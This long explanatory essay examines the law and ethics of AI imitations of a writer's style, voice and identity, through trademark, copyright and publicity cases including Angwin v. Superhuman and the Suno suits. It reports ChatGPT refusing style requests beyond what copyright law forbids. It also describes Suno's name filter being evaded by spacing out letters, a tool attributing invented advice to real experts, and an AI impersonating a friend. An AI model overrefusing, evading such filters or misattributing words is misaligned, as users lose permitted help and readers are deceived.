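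The rule for text is narrower. Deployers must disclose that a text is artificial if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Output (D), the recording in a voice like the columnist's, fits the definition of a deepfake because she is a real person and her listeners would think the recording was authentic. A local business that released it would have to label it, but a hobbyist probably would not. A news site could publish the written columns without any notice if its editor had checked them. The Act requires only disclosure that the content is artificial, which would not correct a belief that the columnist had licensed her voice.

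### What survives copying

A label in a chat window is usually part of the interface, so it is lost when a user copies an AI-written column into a news site's form. If the model writes the label as the first line of the column, the label is copied too, but the user can easily delete it. Neither kind of label can stop someone who wants to deceive, but the second helps an honest user who would otherwise forget to include one.

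An imitation that everyone understands on the site where it was made can lose its context when people share it. In 2020 a website let visitors write spoof Guardian headlines and attach a real contributor's byline and photograph. The law firm Marks & Clerk's *The parody exception to copyright infringement* describes a spoof with racist undertones attributed to the MP David Lammy. People shared it widely with the hashtag #trollingtheguardian, but some still seem to have thought it was genuine. The hashtag was a label of sorts, but it meant little to people who didn't already know about the joke.

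A watermark in AI-written text is copied along with the words. In a common method, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two at each step, and the model picks words from one half, the favoured one, slightly more often. In ordinary writing, about 50% of the words come from the favoured halves, so an 800-word column would have about 400, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 800 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a watermarked column has 480, it is more than five standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by chance in ordinary writing. But if the user rewrites most of the column and the count falls to 420, it looks like ordinary writing. Readers can't see a watermark, so it doesn't clear up their confusion until a platform or an editor with access to the detector checks the text and adds a visible notice.

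A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file, listing the tool that made it and later edits. It suits (D) better than the written columns, because a recording is a file, while text can be copied out of its file without the record. But platforms can strip the record when they convert the recording. Both methods can show that a particular system made something, but not whether the columnist agreed to it.

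A byline is the only one of these that most readers look for. It also answers the main question in a confusion survey.

### The columnist's outputs with a label

Output (A), the private pastiche, needs no label while it stays private, but a disclaimer in the text would help if the user later forwarded it.

A label would remove the most confusion in (B), because nothing else on the page suggests that the columnist wrote it. "AI-generated" would correct readers who think that the invented writer exists, or that the columnist is using a pen name. A fuller note, such as "an AI imitation of her style, written without her involvement", would also correct readers who think she approved it. The note would have to appear at the top, and it would bring her to mind for readers who would not otherwise have thought of her, as the hang tag may have done with Jack Daniel's.

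A note can't remove the confusion in (C) while the columnist's byline stays above it. The Standard used the same layout, with a claimed author at the top and a correction in smaller type below. The user could remove her name or change the heading, as the Standard did, but the column would then no longer be (C).

For (D), a written note in a podcast's description reaches only people who read it. A spoken announcement at the start would reach more listeners, but it would have to make clear both that the voice is synthetic and that she had no part in the recording. Someone who tuned in halfway through, or heard a thirty-second clip, would still hear the voice without the announcement.

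## The case for leaving style free

Even if every reader noticed a label on output (B), the imitation column under an invented byline, the columnist might still object that somebody had taken her way of writing. Copyright law gives her no claim over her style. American courts have also allowed some uses of famous people's names and faces even when surveys found that many people were confused. The reasons behind both rules affect how freely a model should be able to imitate.

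### Why writers need each other's styles

As a boy, Benjamin Franklin taught himself to write by imitating essays in *The Spectator*. He made short notes on an essay, rebuilt it from them a few days later, and compared his version with the original. In 1908 Marcel Proust published a series of newspaper pieces about a diamond fraud, each in the style of a different French author, including Balzac and Flaubert. If Flaubert's heirs had owned his style as well as his copyrights, they could have charged Proust a fee or stopped him.

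Parody and criticism depend on imitation even more directly. A spoof of the columnist is funny only if it sounds like her. A critic who thinks the prices she opens with are a gimmick can make the point best by writing three more openings like hers.

A right in style would also cover much more than a right in a text. Copyright in a column lets its owner stop people from copying that column, whereas the owner of a style would control columns that nobody has written yet, including ones that defend the parking charge.

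It is also hard to say who would own a style. The columnist presumably learned some of her habits from other writers, and someone before her must have opened a column with the price of bread. A court would have to decide who used a habit first, or who made it famous. Either rule would favour established writers over beginners, who imitate the most because they are still learning.

Uncertainty about the rules would add to the harm. Beser, in *False Endorsement or First Amendment?*, imagines a local rock band that wants to put a celebrity's name in a song title. The band can't afford a lawsuit, so it changes the title, even if the song is worse for it and the band would have won. The band at least knows whether it has used a name, but a writer could seldom be sure whether a page was too much like someone else's.

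A confusion test seems to avoid most of these problems. It would have allowed Proust to write about a diamond fraud in Flaubert's style, since Flaubert had been dead for nearly thirty years and nobody thought he had written it. But if a judge applied the test to prose with no name attached, a more famous style would make more readers think of its writer, and the survey would show more confusion. Famous writers would then come close to owning their styles, though no legislature had decided to grant them that right. Keeping style free therefore requires limiting the confusion test as well as copyright.

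### What copyright leaves out

The US copyright statute does not protect ideas, methods or concepts, however original. Anyone may use the method of opening a column with the price of a household item, but a columnist or her newspaper can stop others from copying a particular paragraph about the price of eggs, because that paragraph is expression.

The US Copyright Office considered whether the law should protect artistic style in the first part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2024. It recommended a new federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or likeness. Artists had asked it to cover style as well, because a model can produce work in their manner almost instantly. The Office took the complaint seriously but did not recommend including style, because it saw policy reasons against property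 rights in style and thought existing law already offered some help, for example when an output copies protected expression or a seller misuses an artist's name. It left room to reconsider if those protections proved inadequate.

When ChatGPT began to decline requests for a living writer's exact style, citing copyright, it refused more than copyright law forbids. A pastiche that takes only a writer's habits doesn't infringe the writer's copyright, though a developer may have other reasons for caution, such as lawsuits over the books used to train its models.

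Style and expression can still overlap. According to IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), Nicholas Emiliou, an adviser to the European Union's Court of Justice, warned that closely imitating the style of a single work may mean borrowing elements that are original in combination. A model that draws on hundreds of the columnist's pieces is therefore less likely to infringe copyright than one told to follow a single column paragraph by paragraph.

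### Kraftwerk and the meaning of pastiche

European law now permits some imitations that copy protected material as well as style. The leading case concerns a German rap song from 1997. Its producers, including Moses Pelham, looped about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall" under the whole song without permission, and Kraftwerk sued in 1999.

In 2021 Germany introduced an exception to copyright for caricature, parody and pastiche, and its Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what a pastiche is. The answer came on 14 April 2026. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche must do four things:

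- call an existing work to mind;
- differ from it noticeably;
- use some of its characteristic protected elements;
- engage with it in an artistic or creative dialogue that people can recognise.

The dialogue can be a tribute, a joke, a criticism or an "overt stylistic imitation". Concealed imitation and plagiarism don't qualify.

The German court applied this definition on 3 September 2026 and ruled for Pelham (Klassen-Rock, 2026, *Metall auf Metall*). The dispute continues, and Kraftwerk may still receive damages for the years before the 2021 reform (Preiss, 2026, *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling*).

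An imitation of style alone doesn't need this exception, which covers only the use of protected elements. The ruling matters more for imitations that also borrow a few of the author's phrases, as good pastiches often do.

The EU court, like a trademark court, looked to the audience instead of the imitator's intentions. It is enough that a person familiar with the original can recognise the pastiche. In a confusion survey, however, familiarity can make people more likely to mistake an imitation for the original. The columnist's regular readers are the most likely to get the joke about her cat, but also the most likely to take a serious, unlabelled imitation for her own work. The effect of familiarity depends on whether the work is openly an imitation.

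TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche* argues that the pastiche exception could cover a model's output, such as a picture of a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt, because the exception doesn't depend on intention. According to the post, the exception still has limits, because a model that reproduces a memorised image is copying it, and a generic fantasy landscape draws on the average of the model's training data and isn't in dialogue with any particular work.

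### *Ginger and Fred*

American trademark law itself limits the confusion test. The limit comes from a dispute over Federico Fellini's 1986 film *Ginger and Fred*, about two retired Italian cabaret dancers who had made their living imitating Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued the producers and distributors under section 43(a), claiming that the title made people think she had endorsed the film or that it was about her.

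Ginger Rogers's evidence included a survey of 201 people who expected to go to a cinema within six months. Half saw a card with the film's title, and half saw a real advertisement for the film. When asked whether Rogers "had anything to do with this film, or not", 38% said yes. About 14% of the whole sample also said yes when asked whether she had been involved in making it.

The advertisement seems to have reduced confusion. Judge Sweet reported in *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (S.D.N.Y. 1988) that 43% of those who saw only the title connected the film with Rogers, against 27% of those who saw the advertisement, which gave the title as "Federico Fellini's 'Ginger and Fred'". (Equal groups at those rates would average 35%, so the two courts may have counted slightly different answers.) All 201 people surveyed saw either the title or the advertisement, so there was no control group. Respondents could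 also honestly say that Rogers "had anything to do with" the film, since its characters take their nicknames from her and Astaire.

Sweet dismissed the case because he thought the Lanham Act didn't apply to artistic expression. The appeals court agreed with the result but thought his rule went too far. In the 1989 opinion, reprinted by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Judge Newman wrote that book buyers have as much right as buyers of canned peas not to be misled about a product's source. But he added that people who buy books and films also benefit from the artist's freedom, including the freedom to use ambiguous and ironic titles. Rogers argued that a film-maker should be able to use her name only if there was no other way to say what the film was about. Newman rejected this as too strict, because forbidding particular words can suppress ideas.

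He held that a title using a celebrity's name normally breaks the Lanham Act only if it has no artistic relevance at all to the work, or if it explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content, as the words "an authorized biography" would if they were false. The song title "Bette Davis Eyes" might make a few people think that Davis was involved, but it contains no explicit claim that she was.

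Newman assumed that Rogers's survey was valid but concluded that it showed at most that some people would wrongly infer her involvement. He held that this risk was "so outweighed by the interests in artistic expression" that the Act didn't apply. If he had discounted the survey for one of the usual reasons, such as a leading question or a bad control, a better survey could have saved her claim. Under his rule, her claim would have failed even with a perfect survey that got the same result.

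Judge Griesa agreed that Rogers should lose but expected the line between explicitly and implicitly misleading titles to prove "unsound and unworkable". The columnist's outputs give some support to his doubts, because Newman's rule, which was written for film titles, handles prose fairly well but voices badly. A false byline, as in output (C), is an explicit claim of authorship. Output (B) contains no claim about her, so it would be safe under the rule however many readers guessed that she wrote it. In output (D), the recording in a voice like hers, nobody says who is speaking, so there is no explicit claim in words. Yet listeners who know her may trust the voice more than they would trust a printed name.

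Murray (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dog Toys*, counts six other federal appeals courts that have adopted the rule, and notes that courts now apply it to names and likenesses inside a work as well as to titles. In 2020 a congressional committee wrote that it expected courts to keep using it. But the rule protects only expressive works. The court in *Facenda* declined to apply it because it regarded the programme about the video game as commercial speech, and a corn chip commercial would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

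### The Tiger Woods print

A case about a painting tested the rule against a much higher survey figure. The artist Rick Rush painted Tiger Woods's victory at the 1997 Masters golf tournament, with famous past golfers looking on, and Jireh Publishing sold prints of it. Woods's licensing company, ETW, sued. As *Tiger Woods’ Name and Likeness* explains, ETW had registered his name as a trademark for goods that included art prints, so he was already in the market for them.

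For its survey, ETW showed people the print and asked whether they believed Woods was affiliated or connected with it, or had approved or sponsored it. About 62% said yes, roughly four times the conventional threshold of 15%. But the question combined several relationships, and someone could reasonably say that Woods was "connected" with a picture of himself. The figure therefore can't show how many people thought he had approved the print.

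Judge Graham, writing for the Sixth Circuit majority in 2003, applied Newman's rule and reached the same conclusion about the survey in nearly the same terms. He reasoned that at most some people would wrongly infer that Woods had a connection with the print, that nothing on the print explicitly said so, and that artistic expression outweighed the risk. The court also refused to treat every image of Woods as a trademark, much as an earlier court had for Babe Ruth.

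Judge Clay dissented. He regarded the survey as evidence of actual confusion, which courts usually treat as some of the best evidence a plaintiff can have. He thought the court should have applied the ordinary factors and let a jury weigh the survey.

Clay's objection has some force. A collector who pays more for prints that Woods has approved could lose money by wrongly believing that he approved Rush's. The majority's rule leaves that collector unprotected and Woods without a claim. But it also lets painters portray a public event without asking its participants for permission. If a 62% survey result had been enough to stop Rush, almost any recognisable portrait of a celebrity who sells merchandise would be at risk, because people tend to assume that such pictures need a licence.

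The rule doesn't always protect the artist. In the same year, the same appeals court considered OutKast's song "Rosa Parks", named after the civil rights activist. Beser reports that the judges found the title's artistic relevance "highly questionable" and overturned a ruling in the rap duo's favour. Judges applying the test have to decide what a work of art is about, and they can disagree.

### When the parody is also a brand

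VIP Products, which makes the Bad Spaniels dog toy, relied on this rule against Jack Daniel's. The Ninth Circuit held that the toy was expressive, and VIP won without having to show that buyers weren't confused. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach, holding that Newman's rule does not apply when someone uses a trademark "as a designation of source for the infringer's own goods". VIP had used its altered version of the whiskey's name and label as its own branding on the toy and its tag, so the ordinary confusion test applied. The Court did not decide whether the rule was right in other contexts.

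Fellini's title named one film, and nobody used it to tell one film company's products from another's. VIP used "Bad Spaniels" to brand its dog toy, much as Jack Daniel's uses its own label. For the columnist, a single spoof with her name in the headline is closer to Fellini's title. A satirical newsletter that used her name as its own would be closer to the dog toy. So would a chatbot sold as "Ask" followed by her name, which would use her identity to brand the developer's product.

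VIP lost the exemption but still won on confusion. According to Baker Donelson's *Bad Spaniels, Good Law?*, the trial judge found in January 2025 that the toy's jokes, such as "Old No. 2" in place of "Old No. 7", were enough to make confusion unlikely.

Those same jokes then counted against VIP on a separate claim, dilution by tarnishment, which is harm to a famous mark's reputation through association with something unpleasant. This claim doesn't require confusion. The Supreme Court had held that the dilution statute's exception for noncommercial use could not protect a parody that served as a source identifier, as Fox Rothschild's *Ninth Circuit Rules That a Parodic Dog Toy Does Not Dilute* (2026) explains. So the trial judge barred sales of the toy.

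On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban and ordered judgment for VIP, because Jack Daniel's had not proved tarnishment. TAG Alliances' *A Tarnished Legal Theory and a Reversal* explains that, under the opinion, a parody used as a trademark gets no exemption, but its humour can still affect whether confusion or harm to reputation is likely.

Under Newman's rule, a court could disregard some confusion for the sake of the joke, while the ordinary test treats the joke only as evidence of what buyers believe. That may be enough to protect a good parody, but the protection is less secure because the result can depend on a survey, and Justice Sotomayor had warned that surveys of parodies often pick up respondents' mistaken ideas about when permission is needed. The ordinary test is also slower. The dog toy lawsuit began in 2014, and the appeal that cleared VIP of tarnishment came twelve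 years later, long after Beser's rock band would have given up.

Courts are still working out how much of the rule survives. The Ninth Circuit is considering the question again in *Pepperdine University v. Netflix*, in which the university objects to a fictional basketball team that shares the name of its own teams, the Waves. Hartline (2026), in *It's Time for the Ninth Circuit to Rein In the Rogers Test*, wants the court to narrow the exemption further. A narrower exemption would give script writers more reason to avoid real names, even when viewers are unlikely to mistake the source.

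### Does scale change the argument?

Proust's pastiches took time and unusual skill, and he wrote only a few. Most people who imitate a writer later develop their own style. The law came to tolerate imitation when these limits held. A model can write a column in the columnist's style every minute. In the experiment with creative writing students, training a model on one author's complete works cost about $81.

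Suppose a rival site publishes a new AI column in her style each morning, with a clear label that every reader sees and understands. Readers like it, her newspaper loses subscribers and the editor cuts her to one column a week. Her loss is serious, but a confusion survey would not detect it, because no reader is misled. The court in the 1912 ice cream case wanted to see deception as well as lost sales, and here there is no deception. Her loss comes from competition, and the law usually lets a competitor win customers by offering something similar, so long as it does not copy protected material or mislead them.

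Volume can also increase confusion in a way that surveys miss. If a human parodist publishes ten pastiches of a columnist a year, each with 1,000 readers, and 1% of them think the columnist wrote it, that makes 100 mistakes a year. A site that publishes ten a day, with the same readership and error rate, would cause 36,500. A survey of any one of these columns would find the same 1%, far below the level that courts care about. A threshold set as a share of readers doesn't reflect the total number of mistakes.

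A large number of imitations could also lower the survey figure while her loss grows. If hundreds of columns open with the price of eggs, readers will stop associating that opening with her and will be less likely to think she wrote any given imitation. Her style, already common property in law, will have become so in practice. The confusion test would show an improvement even though she had lost most of what made her recognisable.

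This weakens the assumption that leaving style free does little harm to the imitated writer, but it doesn't affect the rest of the case. The price opening is still a method that anyone should be able to use, parodists still need to sound like their targets, and it is still hard to tell who first wrote in a particular way. A remedy aimed at volume or copying would therefore do less damage than a right in style.

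Copyright law already has some tools of this kind. EU copyright exceptions are subject to the "three-step test", under which an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the copyright owner. TechnoLlama suggests that large-scale commercial generation could fail this test if its outputs replaced the original in its own market, even if each output would otherwise qualify as a pastiche. The US Copyright Office raised the same concern in the third part of its AI report, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. It argued that whether developers may train models on copyrighted books without permission should depend partly on the effect of thousands of AI-generated romance novels competing with the ones the model learned from. Because that approach is based on what the developer copied and the effect on the market, it does not threaten a person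 who writes one romance in another novelist's style.

Scale also increases the harm from restricting style. A judge who wrongly stops a pastiche affects one defendant and perhaps some cautious imitators. A developer that sets its model to refuse every request for a living writer's style applies the rule to every user, with no hearing. The refusal would stop the site that publishes ten imitations a day, if the site used that model and named the writer in its requests. It would also stop a teenager who wanted to study the columnist as Franklin studied *The Spectator*, by comparing her own attempt with the model's.

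## Objections to imitation that do not depend on confusion

Suppose a company charges $5 a month for a chatbot called "Ask" followed by a columnist's name. It answers questions about city politics as she might. A notice on every screen explains that software writes the answers and that she has no part in the product, and every subscriber reads and believes it. A confusion survey would find nobody misled. The columnist could still object that the company needed her consent to sell her name and judgement, and that a notice is no substitute for it.

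### Laws that require consent

American law already contains a version of this view, called the right of publicity. Copyright concerns the copying of works, but a publicity case, as Schneider explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, depends on whether a company used somebody's identity for commercial purposes without consent. The rules vary widely by state. In an essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), the journalist Julia Angwin complains that some states cover only advertising while others cover every commercial use, and that some protect only celebrities.

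New York's statute grew out of a case brought by a private person. In 1902 the state's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait had appeared without her permission on about 25,000 advertisements for flour. She complained that people recognised her and jeered, a harm that did not depend on anyone being confused about who milled the flour. The legislature responded the next year with the law that is now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law.

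Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanour to use "the name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice of any living person" for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets the person sue to stop the use and recover damages, and a jury can award extra damages if the defendant acted knowingly. The plaintiff doesn't have to be famous or to show that anyone was confused. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice actors' claims under these sections went ahead after their trademark claims failed.

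California has a similar statute, and its courts also recognise a broader right that protects a person's "identity". Bette Midler won her soundalike case under that right.

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which amended state law in 2024, covers a simulated voice as well as a real one, provided that people can readily identify whose voice it is. It also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. A service built to clone one singer could meet that description, but a general chatbot probably would not.

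The version of the NO FAKES bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would create a federal right covering digital replicas, defined as highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or visual likeness. It had not become law by March 2026, when Angwin called it too narrow.

| Law | What it protects | Does it cover written style? | Must anyone be confused? |
|---|---|---|---|
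| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Name, portrait, picture, likeness and voice of a living person | No | No |
| California's judge-made right | Identity | Unsettled | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | No | No, but a false impression can defeat one exception |
| NO FAKES bill, 2025 version | Realistic replicas of a voice or visual likeness | No | No, but a false impression can defeat one exception |

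Output (C) uses the columnist's name and (D) uses a voice like hers, so these laws could apply to both if the user published them for trade. Output (B), the pastiche under an invented byline, uses neither. The statutes offer almost no protection against someone who imitates only a person's writing style.

### An Elvis show that nobody took for Elvis

A court considered an openly advertised imitation long before software could make one. *The Big El Show* was a stage production in which a singer dressed, moved and sang like Elvis Presley, who had died in 1977. Presley's estate sued the producer, Rob Russen, and in 1981 a federal judge in New Jersey ruled on its request for a preliminary injunction. The judge thought that one pose in a jumpsuit was probably a trademark.

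The audience knew that Presley was dead, but the judge still thought the estate was likely to win its publicity claim. Russen argued that the show was protected speech, but the judge gave that argument little weight because the show mainly copied Presley and added little of its own. On that reasoning, a closer imitation has a weaker defence, even though the audience knows just as well that they are watching an imitator.

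However, the judge declined to issue a preliminary injunction on the publicity claim because the estate had not shown that waiting for a trial would cause it irreparable harm. He granted one on the trademark claims because ticket buyers might think the estate had approved the show.

In a more recent case, Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, sued NeoCortext over Reface, its face-swapping app. According to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*, Judge Wesley Hsu refused to dismiss Young's publicity claim in September 2023. California allows a free speech defence when the defendant has significantly transformed the person's likeness, but that defence did not end the case at this stage. The claim proceeded even though somebody who swaps a face can hardly be confused about having done so.

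### *Angwin v. Superhuman*

Angwin learned from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, that Grammarly had been offering her advice for sale. Two days after he published it, she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York. Grammarly's Expert Review was part of a package that cost subscribers $12 a month.

Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what a subscriber saw. After receiving a piece of writing, the software displayed "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments under her name, such as "Clarify the 'so what' after each finding", appeared beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and another button put an example into the subscriber's text.

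She brought two claims under California law, one under New York's sections 50 and 51, and one for unjust enrichment. None of them requires confusion. She alleges that the company designed the tool so that customers would think the experts were giving the advice or were at least associated with it. She adds that a student who followed the advice and got a bad grade might blame her. But these allegations are details of the harm, and she would still have a case without them.

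A consent claim is also easier to bring for many people at once. Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the company used without permission, a group she estimates at hundreds of people or more. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that they ranged from famous authors to obscure academics. The central question for all of them is whether Superhuman asked permission. Unlike the artists suing Midjourney over their styles, an obscure academic in Angwin's class doesn't need to show that any subscriber had heard of her.

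#### Attribution or impersonation

Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, defended the company in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, an interview by editor-in-chief Nilay Patel, whose name the tool had also used. Mehrotra apologised, called Expert Review a bad feature that few people had used, and said the company had decided before Angwin sued to remove it. But he considered her claims without merit. He said that the tool attributed ideas and did not impersonate anyone, that each suggestion named and linked to the work that inspired it, and that notices at the top and bottom of the panel made clear that the company had no relationship with the experts.

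Patel answered that Angwin had sued over the company's commercial use of people's names without their consent, not over impersonation. Mehrotra left that argument for the court, but he warned that treating every reference to someone's work as a use of their name would "break the internet", because people could no longer discuss each other.

The attribution defence works well when the software reports what a writer has actually written, but badly when it predicts what the writer would say. The tool credited Patel's podcast with inspiring a tip about adding "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline, but Patel said he had never given such advice in more than 15 years as an editor. Someone who followed the link would not have found the tip in the podcast. Mehrotra himself said that software can't tell from the published result how an editor edits.

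Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, admitted that ordinary chatbots do something similar. If a user pastes in a draft and asks for an edit in Newton's manner, the chatbot will comply without his permission or even any fine print. He thought Expert Review was worse, though by less than he would have liked, because Grammarly had turned that ability into a product that sold real people's identities. He also noticed that subscribers could not choose their reviewer. The product offered them Angwin without their asking for her, and Mehrotra told Patel that the names came straight from the underlying language models.

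The case is before Judge John Koeltl, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026).

### What a survey of Grammarly's subscribers would have shown

Subscribers knew software was writing the comments, so the relevant figure is the share who believed Angwin had agreed to take part. Grammarly promoted the tool as offering "insights from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts". A few hundred words down a support page, Newton found a statement that the experts had no affiliation with the company. Patel also pointed to check marks beside the names, which made them look official. Mehrotra's notices on the panel would have made subscribers less likely to believe Angwin had agreed, if they read them.

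A researcher could show the panel to subscribers and ask who wrote the comment, whether anybody had approved it, and why they thought so. An obvious control is the same panel with an invented expert, but subscribers may assume that any expert named in a paid product has agreed to be there. Suppose 50% think Angwin approved the comments and 45% think the same of the invented expert. Net confusion is then 5%, which a court would normally treat as evidence for the defendant, although half the subscribers were wrong about Angwin. A better control would be the panel with no name, because the dispute is about using a real person's name.

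The researcher would also have had to run the survey before March 2026. Once newspapers had covered the dispute, many subscribers would have known that the experts never agreed, and the figure would have fallen for reasons unrelated to the product's design.

Even a well-run confusion survey would not affect Angwin's claim. If the panel had carried the words "Julia Angwin has not agreed to this" in large type, almost no one would have been misled. The company would still have used her name in a product it sold without the written consent that New York law requires.

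### Typing a musician's name into Suno

Suno is a service that generates songs from written requests. On 31 August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued it in Massachusetts, where it is based. Earlier suits against Suno by record companies, publishers and musicians had mainly concerned copyright, and Suno argues in those cases that training on existing music is fair use. That argument does not answer Isbell's suit, which relies on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico and on an Illinois biometric data law.

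In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Isbell, Lowery and colleagues allege that Suno built a system that lets users generate imitations of musicians by entering their names. Typing only "Ed Calle", the name of a saxophonist and plaintiff, produced two Latin jazz songs titled with his name, each with a picture of a saxophone and palm trees. According to Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026), Isbell's name produced an Americana song that the plaintiffs say imitated his clear vocals and country twang.

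Suno has said that it does not use artists' names as a category of training data and that it filters them out of requests. The plaintiffs say they got past the filter by putting a space between each letter. Typing Tom Waits's name that way produced a song called "Tin Cup Psalm", in which they hear his growl, and typing Michael Jackson's produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a picture of a white glove. In another test, they saved the vocals from a song generated with the name of the country group The Chicks and used them to sing an advertising slogan for Ford, the company whose commercial Midler sued over.

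These examples vary in strength as evidence. The Jackson songs are hard to explain unless the system connects his name with his act, and Calle's saxophone is nearly as strong. But Israel Kamakawiwo'ole's name is recognisably Hawaiian, so a system that had never encountered his music might still produce a ukulele. The lyrics generated for The Chicks include "Chicks, chicks, you got me humming", which suggests that the software was partly responding to an ordinary word. The plaintiffs argue that because they entered only the name, everything in the song must come from what Suno had learned about the musician. To test that, they would need a control like the one in a confusion survey, such as an invented Hawaiian name or an equally suggestive name for an invented band.

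When the filter catches a name, Suno displays a message saying that it doesn't reference artists directly and suggests similar styles, which for Taylor Swift include country pop. The plaintiffs also take this as proof that the system recognised her. Some part of the service did, but a simple list that pairs names with genres would produce the same message.

People who type a musician's name into Suno know that the musician didn't make the resulting song, so a survey of users would find very little source confusion. Nor would it resolve the dispute over whose permission is needed. Musicians often don't own the copyright in their recordings, and companies including Warner Music and BMG have made licensing deals with Suno. Complete Music Update points out that publicity rights belong to the musicians. If the suit succeeds, a label's licence for the recordings would not be enough.

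A Suno spokesperson responded that the company exists to help people make original music, "not to trade on anyone's name", and defended its filters. No judge had yet considered the claims when the suit was reported. Other publicity claims over AI products, including those in *Young*, *Lehrman* and *Greene v. Google*, have survived a first attempt to have them dismissed, but each involved a face or a voice. Isbell and his fellow plaintiffs go further, arguing that an instrumentalist's or composer's "recognizable musical persona" identifies that person just as a voice does. If a court accepted that argument, a novelist could try to make the same one about prose.

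### Why a replica might wrong someone who is not mistaken for it

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call a partial recreation of a real person in digital form a digital duplicate. In *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024) they propose a minimum standard for making and using one. The person must give informed consent, the duplicate must do at least some good, and anyone who deals with it must be able to tell what it is. The people responsible must limit its harms, and the setting must not call for the real person's presence, as an apology plausibly does.

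Consent and openness are separate conditions, and each can fail without the other. The "Ask" chatbot is open but lacks consent. The opposite failure may have happened on TikTok. *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?* (Miraflor, 2026) describes a woman who believed she was chatting with a friend there and then found that she had been talking to an AI the whole time. If the friend had chosen to let software reply for her, the woman who got the replies would still have had grounds for complaint, though the friend would not.

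In a second 2024 paper, Danaher and Nyholm ask whether duplicates could make people less valuable by making them less scarce, which they call the scarcity problem. The columnist might have this worry even about a chatbot she had approved. Her personal replies to readers' letters mean something partly because she can't write many of them.

Daniel Dennett, who answered questions for the experiment in which experts tried to tell his words from a model's, objected to AI systems that pass for human beings. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023) he compared them to counterfeit money. He wanted the law to punish both those who make them and those who pass them on, because each one weakens the trust people rely on when dealing with strangers. The deception he objected to need not involve a particular person, so the invented writer in (B) would trouble him even if no reader thought of the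 columnist. He also wanted technical marks that would expose counterfeits, so a clearly labelled "Ask" chatbot would escape his objection, although it would fail Danaher and Nyholm's test.

#### Invented quotations

Angwin called Expert Review "a deepfake of my mind" in an essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. Expert Review went further than imitating style by supplying opinions in her name. The tool misrepresents her if those opinions are wrong, and if they are right, it gives away advice she might have been paid for.

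An invented quotation is the plainest case of misrepresentation. The US Supreme Court explained in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that readers normally take quotation marks to mean that the speaker used those words, and that a made-up quotation can harm someone by attributing an admission or an ugly attitude to them. A label protects against this only while it stays with the words. If the "Ask" chatbot says that the parking charge is theft, a subscriber who knows it is software may repeat the line at a council meeting as something the columnist said, perhaps having forgotten where he read it. The chatbot did not confuse the subscriber, but his listeners will wrongly believe that the columnist said it.

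#### The dead and the unknown

Expert Review also gave advice under the name of the feminist author bell hooks, who died in 2021, but Section 50 protects only living people. New York's separate 2020 law for the dead originally imposed liability for putting a digital replica of a dead performer in a scripted film only if the public was likely to think the use was authorised. A prominent disclaimer in the credits was enough to avoid liability. So New York required consent for the living but used something close to a confusion test for these replicas of the dead. This difference is understandable, since a dead performer can't be asked and her heirs may want money more than they want to protect her. But people can leave instructions about their replicas, and a disclaimer doesn't ensure that anyone follows them.

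Private people have a surprisingly good legal position, at least when someone uses their identity to sell something. Some have sued websites for using their old yearbook photographs or personal details to attract paying customers. *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that such cases tend to go badly for the websites.

Trademark law and section 50 leave a gap for noncommercial uses. Imagine that some parents build a chatbot that imitates the school secretary, label it a joke and pass it around. It begins with the weather and signs off with the lunch menu, as she always does, and its answers are a little more stupid than hers would be. Nobody confuses it with her and nobody profits, so neither law helps her much. She still has to face those parents at the school gate, much as Roberson had to face people who had seen the flour posters.

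### Biography, satire and ordinary influence

If using someone's identity always required consent, people could block any portrayal they disliked. A politician could refuse permission for a hostile biography, and a columnist could forbid a spoof of her column. Robert Graves wrote *I, Claudius* in the first person as a Roman emperor, and a novelist who did the same with a recent prime minister would need approval from the prime minister or the family. People with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse. A confusion test avoids this problem because readers of a biography or an obvious spoof know who wrote it.

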